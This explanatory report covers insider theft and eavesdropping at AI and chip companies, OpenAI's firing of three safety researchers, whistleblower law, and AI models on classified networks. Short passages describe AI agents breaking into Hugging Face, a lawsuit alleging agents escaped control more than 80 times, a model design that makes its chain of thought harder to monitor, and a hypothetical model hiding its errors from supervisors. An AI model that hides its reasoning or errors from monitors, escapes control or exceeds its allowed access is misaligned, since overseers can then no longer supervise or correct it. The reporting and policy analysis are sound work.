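About 99 of every 100 people flagged have done nothing wrong. If each case took an investigator one working day, one round of testing would occupy four or five investigators for a year. For even half of the flagged people to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest employee in 10,000. Real monitoring is unlikely to come close to that, and it will catch well under 99 percent of the guilty if they behave as Snowden did.

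False alarms also do harm beyond wasting time. Investigators who have cleared hundreds of innocent colleagues may stop looking carefully at the next case. Employees who have seen a friend lose access over one may decide, as some members of Teixeira's unit did, that it is kinder not to report anything.

An agency can raise the share of flagged people who are guilty by testing only employees it already has some other reason to worry about. Suppose supervisors have reported 500 employees for repeatedly looking at material outside their jobs, and 5 of the 10 bad actors are among them. The same test now flags 4.95 guilty people and 4.95 innocent ones, so half of those flagged are guilty. However, the agency never tests the other five bad actors, and the approach depends on supervisors being willing to report. Two-person rules and narrower access avoid the statistical problem because they restrict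 everyone equally, so nobody has to guess who is disloyal. They also delay honest employees on every restricted task, which is probably one reason agencies were so slow to adopt them.

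## Theft and eavesdropping cases at frontier AI companies

The NSA and the CIA could at least require everyone on their networks to hold a clearance, and prosecutors could charge leakers with disclosing classified information. Frontier AI companies mostly rely on employment contracts, trade-secret law and their own security staff. Their two best-documented cases involve engineers. A jury has convicted Linwei Ding of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of bugging a conference room at OpenAI. He denies it and has not yet stood trial.

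### The recorder behind the television

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it around September 28 and had encrypted its contents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

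OpenAI said nothing in public for two weeks. On October 5 a camera installed after the first recorder was found filmed Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day he left a bag unattended in another room. It contained a second, similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the criminal complaint. The FBI arrested him on October 9.

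Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The Justice Department says he had no authority to attend meetings in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. He faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that he has pleaded not guilty.

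Much of the evidence comes from AI tools. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked a workplace assistant about meeting rooms and executives' calendars. They also say someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding a recorder. Some of those questions included technical identifiers matching the device behind the television, according to the Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). OpenAI says its own models helped it trace the recorder to him. The questions seem to have become evidence only after the recorder was found, so the records helped identify a suspect but did not prevent the recording.

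### What the recordings contained

When the case became public on October 13, OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, printed the full statement. The statement did not mention conversations, which the recorder was meant to capture.

On November 23, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files, totalling more than 160 hours, on Alfozan's personal laptop. They said he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. The recorder that staff found had been in place for only about two days, so if prosecutors are right, most of the recording took place earlier and OpenAI missed it. Photographs on Alfozan's phone support this, because they show at least one other hidden recorder,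 according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The routine check ended the recording, but dozens of meetings had probably leaked by then.

At a hearing the next day, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. That does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because many trade secrets are neither weights nor code. Prosecutors also say, for example, that Alfozan photographed a confidential document listing the terms of a deal with another company.

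### A case without a named sponsor

Prosecutors have not said why Alfozan would have made the recordings or whether anyone asked him to. In October they wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

Prosecutors base their case for keeping him in custody on his Saudi connections. A member of the royal family repeatedly urged him on WhatsApp to come home and join an AI initiative, and he replied that he would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested. He had a salary of $385,000 and a $2.2 million equity grant. Prosecutors also say he was in contact with the Saudi communications minister and searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with the minister's department. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way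 ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later.

Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known among people who connect Silicon Valley with the kingdom, so his contact with officials was not strange in itself. He also had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November 6, which would be odd for someone planning to leave for good. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer and say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

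In mid-November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Judge Alex Tse had refused him bail in October because he might flee, but granted it on November 24 on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

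On the public evidence, this is a case of alleged eavesdropping by an insider. Prosecutors have not called it espionage. Their concern about flight has a precedent in a case at Twitter. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics. Ali Alzabarah, a second employee accused of helping the officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

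Prosecution also exposes the company's secrets to more people. The judge in Alfozan's trial has said he is worried that the defence is not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The Manhattan Project avoided this by quietly dismissing suspects or posting them elsewhere, but a company does not have the option of drafting them into the Army.

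### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to prosecutors. The files described the specialised chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. A competitor could have learned from them how to build systems for training such models, though they did not include the weights of a finished model.

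While Ding was copying the files, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded his own AI company in China. Google did not know about the job offer or the company. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work when he was in China.

In December 2023 Google detected another upload by Ding and questioned him. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Snowden had similarly satisfied a curious colleague with an explanation. Google's investigators searched Ding's earlier network activity only after the company learned, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. They then found the year of uploads.

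On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, so prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese intelligence officer had recruited him. They instead cited his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote about helping China reach an international standard in computing infrastructure. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

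Google's logs let its investigators establish which files had left and when, which the CIA could not do after the Vault 7 theft. But for about a year and a half the logs did not alert Google to the theft, and the decisive clue came from a public event in Beijing. If Ding had stayed away from investors for a few more weeks, he might have left the country before anyone looked.

His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access is still a weakness. It helps engineers solve problems quickly, but it also means that a thief can collect material from outside his own job without breaking into anything.

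### A hacked forum and careless suppliers

In early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and also told the board, but they did not tell the FBI or the public. The *New York Times* reported the intrusion only in July 2024, citing two unnamed people.

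The executives reasoned that the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual without links to a foreign government. Outsiders had no way to check this for more than a year. The separation between the forum and the model systems protected the weights. But researchers write down their algorithmic insights for colleagues in such forums, where an intruder can copy them, and an account of which approaches worked is one of the most useful things a competitor could read.

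Suppliers hold much of this written knowledge. AI companies pay outside firms to recruit people who write sample answers, grade a model's responses and test it for faults. The instructions for this work reveal what a developer is trying to improve. In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, one of the largest of these firms, had kept project files for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some carried the client's confidentiality markings. Scale then disabled public sharing.

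In spring 2026, Mercor, a competitor of Scale, confirmed a breach that had started with a compromised open-source tool. *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. A breach like this can happen without any mistake by the client. A subcontractor on classified US work needs its own facility clearance, whereas an AI company's supplier has to meet only the standards that the client writes into the contract and checks. The client may also never learn of a loss unless the supplier notices and reports it.

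### Nvidia and the coffee shop in Palo Alto

In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence suspected China's Ministry of State Security of recruiting Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, to form a relationship with Jensen Huang and gather information about him. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI. Rai adds in *From Nvidia to Micron* that Nvidia opened its own investigation and that China's foreign ministry called the story unsubstantiated.

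Jensen Huang admitted an affair but denied wrongdoing, and he left his post on November 12. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, confirmed that the Justice Department was investigating Alice Huang and her company, according to The Straits Times' *US probing alleged Chinese spy tied to former Nvidia CEO*. The existence of an investigation does not establish that she was a spy or that any secret changed hands.

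Even if the suspicion is correct, chip designs may not have been the main target. Megaspeed was already under scrutiny over allegations that it had helped Chinese entities get Nvidia chips that US export rules deny them. Someone close to the chief executive might be more useful for introductions and business decisions than for documents. Compartments would offer little protection in either case, because a chief executive must know about most of the company's work. Vladimir Pasechnik was valuable to Britain because his knowledge was similarly broad.

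Prosecutors have given more detail about a Russian operation near Palo Alto. *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the indictment of Igor D'iu, a Russian national, on charges of acting as an agent of a foreign government and stalking employees of a technology and defence company that supports Ukraine. The indictment does not name the company, but *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces.

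D'iu allegedly had instructions to sit in a coffee shop near the office, pick out employees and photograph their laptop screens. He also allegedly left his own laptop at chosen spots so that others could use it remotely to try to collect information. Prosecutors say he searched for the home addresses of several staff, including a senior executive. FBI counterintelligence agents caught him in October. Palantir does not train frontier models, but AI researchers also work in coffee shops, where office locks and turnstiles don't protect their screens.

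### Closed buildings and former intelligence officers

AI companies have started to copy some methods from classified programmes. According to Constantin's summary of a November 2026 *Financial Times* report, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also separates private meeting rooms from public ones and applies different access rules to each area. Meta's laboratory for superintelligence (AI that would far exceed human abilities) occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The newspaper cited one unnamed person familiar with the plans at each company, so these details are plausible but unconfirmed.

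In August 2025 OpenAI also made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

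Separate meeting zones are a sensible defence against a listening device in a conference room. Alfozan was not entitled to attend the executives' meetings, but he apparently walked into the room when it was empty. A barrier that opened only for people on a list might have kept him out. It would not have stopped Ding, who worked from his own desk with files he was allowed to open.

Meta's closed building also keeps colleagues in other departments from overhearing research. Lockheed separated its Skunk Works from the rest of the company for similar reasons. This separation is easier to maintain for one laboratory within a larger company than for a company whose whole business is frontier AI, where almost all staff would belong inside the closed area.

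Former intelligence officers can help a company recognise an approach by a foreign service, and they know how investigators combine small signs of trouble. They cannot eliminate the false alarms that every insider-threat programme produces. Monitoring also catches people whose motives are very different from a spy's. OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, reportedly by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. If a company treats such cases like spying, employees may report less to its security team.

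Anthropic says in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have targeted the company and that it expects more of them. It also warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its employees. The filing is stronger evidence than most press reports because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, but it does not give the number of fake applicants or establish that any were hired.

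Identity checks should stop most fake applicants, but they would not have stopped Ding or Alfozan, who both worked under their real names. A private employer cannot carry out the kind of investigation required for a Top Secret clearance, and it depends on the government to learn whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives call this help one-sided.

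### Losses that nobody would notice

Shortly before Alfozan's arrest, an AI researcher turned whistleblower suggested that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic but offered no evidence, according to Daily Sabah. Clayton told an interviewer that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities". He cited the OpenAI case as an example of how far people will go, but did not call it state-sponsored, according to Asianet Newsable.

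The infiltration claim has no direct evidence so far, but it is plausible because Soviet intelligence had several sources inside Los Alamos while Groves's security staff were looking for them. The lack of exposed spies is weak evidence against the claim, since a competent spy would avoid the mistakes that revealed the known cases. In those cases, Ding appeared at a public event, and someone left a recorder where a routine check could find it.

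A recorder or an upload leaves evidence, but a researcher who sits in meetings he is entitled to attend and later describes them to someone else leaves almost none. An intruder who reads an internal forum with a stolen password also leaves little evidence if the company keeps poor records of who reads what. Theft of weights should be easier to spot because the files are large, but the CIA missed the Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks announced it, and a foreign service that stole weights would have no reason to announce it.

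Companies probably lose secrets most often through hiring, much of which is legal. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate legal hiring from theft. Hundreds of Apple employees have moved to OpenAI, which plans to sell its own devices. Apple now claims that OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets through job candidates and new hires (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, moved tens of thousands of confidential files from his Apple laptop to a personal computer. OpenAI denies the theft, accuses Apple of using unfair employment agreements to trap its staff, and has countersued over trade secrets of its own. No court has ruled on either company's claims.

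The dispute between Apple and OpenAI concerns devices rather than AI models, but the same problem arises when researchers move between AI laboratories. Apple could build much of its case on file transfers, which leave records. OpenAI has voluntarily agreed not to use the trade secrets that Apple says former Apple employees took. Such a promise is workable for a list of documents but would be very difficult to enforce for what hundreds of engineers remember.

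## The dispute over safety disclosures at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team was trying to find out who had told a reporter how the company's newest model worked. The team questioned several employees, including three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Around the start of October OpenAI fired all three. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. All three deny leaking anything, and Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of working for a rival or a foreign state.

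### A trade secret that worried safety researchers

The leak concerned an algorithmic insight. Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read these steps to learn why a model acted as it did. OpenAI used them to investigate how hundreds of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September, writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra can pass information back through some of its layers before it produces the next piece of text, a technique called recurrent depth. This seems to make the model more capable and cheaper to run, but OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to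 monitor than those of earlier models. Competitors would like to know about such a technique, and so would outsiders who worry about models that people can't supervise.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that a new method made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of the leak. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information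 to The Information.

Each researcher reports a different explanation. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and that she reported the mistake within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected to something Wang did afterwards, but the company has not said what.

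### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside safety auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

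OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that the Financial Express printed in full. They said they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed that the industry needed to keep its models monitorable.

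Some of the evidence fits OpenAI's account. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. If OpenAI fired people for open criticism, it would probably have fired him sooner. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to say little, since a precise accusation could expose private employment matters or reveal the confidential information at issue.

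But the three explanations are hard to reconcile, and all three researchers were pushing for limits on AI development that could cost OpenAI money. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong reasons to deny it. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether investigators identified The Information's source. Without those facts, an outsider can't tell which side is right. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had not enforced before.

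### How one conversation can be a leak and safety work

Balesni's dealings with Greenblatt could look like either. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

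A researcher would see this as ordinary safety work, since companies cannot agree to avoid a design unless somebody talks to people outside his own company, and Greenblatt had already had the idea. A security officer might object that when an OpenAI employee urges the industry not to adopt a particular design, readers can infer that OpenAI is considering it, even if the text contains no technical detail. Permission to speak to someone also does not determine what one may tell them, and Balesni decided for himself which details were sensitive.

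Korbak's position was even more awkward because he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's security team suspected of leaking, was therefore also working on an investigation that OpenAI had approved. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal.

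OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, though using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect a conversation if a spy later gets hold of the phone, but they also destroy the record that could have cleared Korbak, so an investigator has to decide whether to take his word.

Clearer rules would have removed some of this ambiguity. In October Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Under such a rule, Balesni would have known not to disclose Astra's design, but he might still have wondered whether he could propose a ban on such designs.

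### Congress, California and the outside assessors

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, but the letter has no legal force. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

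The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors, but it did not. On November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The new arrangement strictly limits conversations, though. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says that Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may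 disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these rules, Korbak would have known what was allowed, but an employee outside the approved group cannot raise a serious concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing about it.

California sued OpenAI on the day it signed these agreements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state's account is accurate, even a regulator with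 subpoenas may depend on employees to learn what happened.

### Disputes since 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling highly capable AI, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The commentary *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses the account Aschenbrenner gave on a podcast that June. He said he had sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed him over a safety-planning document he had shared with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that colleagues often shared documents in this way. OpenAI denied that his security warnings had led to his dismissal.

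Balesni's defence is almost the same, but OpenAI has been much less specific this time. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act it fired him for. He then repeated the reason in public, and thezvi suspects that the embarrassment led OpenAI to say less in 2026.

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement can silence someone who reveals no secrets. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the first reports.

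Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details about the risks themselves and blamed their confidentiality agreements for this. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If companies provided one, they accepted that employees should try it before going public.

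By July 2026 staff were criticising the whole industry's pace. Wang was among 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for government action to slow AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of employees at frontier laboratories. Signing a petition reveals no protected information, so no security office could treat it as a leak, but it also gives the public no evidence about any particular model.

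### What the law protects at AI companies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some employees who report dangers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee with a contract under California law who reports a violation of it. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The limits of this group are unclear. Korbak and Balesni probably belonged to it, but an engineer who maintains servers may not.

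California Labor Code § 1107 (2025) sets a high threshold of harm, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection.

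Under SB 53, employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or people at the company with authority to investigate, according to the National Law Review. The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations, so the law would probably not have protected the three researchers' conversation with Greenblatt, even if they had warned of a catastrophic risk. It could protect their complaints to managers, but only if OpenAI dismissed them because of those complaints, which the company denies.

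SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to directors. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The protections therefore do not cover workers at suppliers such as Mercor and Scale AI.

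No federal law fills these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, lawbreaking or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, showed no further action as of June 2026. Twenty-two organisations have endorsed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it had only six cosponsors.

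### Contractors and classified work

Employees of an AI company gain some federal protection when the company works for the government. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 forbids contractors and subcontractors to punish employees for reporting lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste connected with a federal contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. If the government does not remedy a reprisal, the employee can sue.

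Those rules do not cover work for intelligence agencies. Congress gave intelligence contractors separate protection in 2018, five years after Snowden's leaks. These contractors can report similar problems to the agency's leadership, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they cannot sue over a reprisal and must rely on the executive branch to correct it.

A 1998 law sets out how an intelligence employee or contractor can bring an "urgent concern" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and pass it to the head of the agency, who has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may still contact the committees after telling the inspector general, but must follow the agency's instructions for doing so securely. The law covers serious abuses and deficiencies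 in intelligence activities, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

None of these laws allows anyone to give classified information to a person who lacks clearance or a need to know. They protect whistleblowers from dismissal only if both the subject and the recipient of the disclosure are permitted.

### An engineer who finds a lawful danger

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco holds a Top Secret clearance and adapts her company's model for a military network. In classified tests the model sometimes hides its errors from the people supervising it, and she fears it will eventually cause a fatal accident. Nobody is breaking the law, and the company has met its contract. The military customer has read the test results, and both it and the company want to proceed.

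She starts with a cleared manager, who shares her need-to-know. She works on deployment rather than risk assessment, so she may not be a covered employee under SB 53. If she isn't, and she has no legal violation to report, that law would not protect her. Even a covered employee would need reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale California requires, and an accident that killed ten soldiers would not meet that threshold.

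The manager tells her to drop the matter. SB 53 lists the state attorney general as a possible recipient, but his staff would not normally have access to a military programme, and California cannot release federal secrets. If she sends them the test results, she could face prosecution.

The 2013 federal law offers her more protection because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken. She could take the results through a secure channel to the Defense Department's inspector general. She has a reasonable case if she can point to particular tests and explain how the failure could kill someone. Her case is much weaker if she argues only that models are becoming harder to monitor, as Korbak and Balesni did, because that danger may be substantial but not specific. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests extending protection to anyone who reasonably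 believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

If the customer were the CIA, she would depend on the weaker intelligence rules. She could still report a specific danger, but the agency might answer that accepting a known risk is a policy decision and therefore not an urgent concern.

If the inspector general believes her but concludes that the officials had the authority to accept the risk, the model stays in use, though the law still forbids the company to fire her for reporting it. At that point she has exhausted every protected route. Giving the results to METR or a newspaper would be a leak, however good her reasons, and US courts have not accepted a public-interest defence under the Espionage Act.

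### Do trusted channels reduce leaks?

The bargain in the "Right to Warn" letter is based on the assumption that people who can safely raise concerns inside a company will not need to take them outside. The known cases give this some support. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo made their criticisms widely known only after they had left, and the three researchers argued their case inside OpenAI for months before they published a letter. According to Casar's letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The *New York Times* later reported the exchange. Somebody must have disclosed it to the newspaper, and there would have been much less to disclose if executives had acted on the warning.

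This evidence is limited because people who complained internally and were satisfied rarely appear in the news. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies with better internal complaint channels have fewer leaks.

There is also evidence against the argument. The Information got its story about Astra while OpenAI's researchers were openly debating the same design with the company's chief scientist. The State Department has had a protected channel for dissent since 1971, but when 51 of its officials used it in 2016 to urge military strikes against the Syrian government, their memo still reached the *New York Times*. A complaint signed by many people is also another document that can leak. And a dissent channel does not stop people with other motives, such as Teixeira, who wanted to impress his friends, or Ding, who wanted to build a company.

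Channels for complaints probably reduce leaks by conscientious employees, as long as someone with the power to change a decision hears them. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends a channel that must resolve complaints rather than just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees and keeps their names secret.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may have made employees trust OpenAI's own channels less. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. That fear may prevent some careless disclosures. But an employee who still wants to warn someone, and thinks he could be fired for talking to METR, may decide that an anonymous message to a reporter is safer.

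## Frontier models inside classified government work

That engineer is fictional, but several AI companies now supply models for classified military and intelligence networks. Officials usually announce the contracts but not what they ask the models to do, so these programmes are classified rather than covert. They bring together two sets of secrets that used to be kept separately, the government's information and a company's model weights, and each side has to trust the other's staff.

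### Models on classified networks

Anthropic entered this market early, announcing Claude Gov in June 2025 as models available only to US national security agencies. It said that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and that the models refused to work with classified material less often than ordinary Claude models did.

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the deals followed a major contract dispute with Anthropic, which is not on the list. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the military use its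 models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist.

The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which support "highly restricted data" (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts when the department made its announcement, while others were still settling the details. The announcement therefore does not show that all eight companies had models running on classified networks that day.

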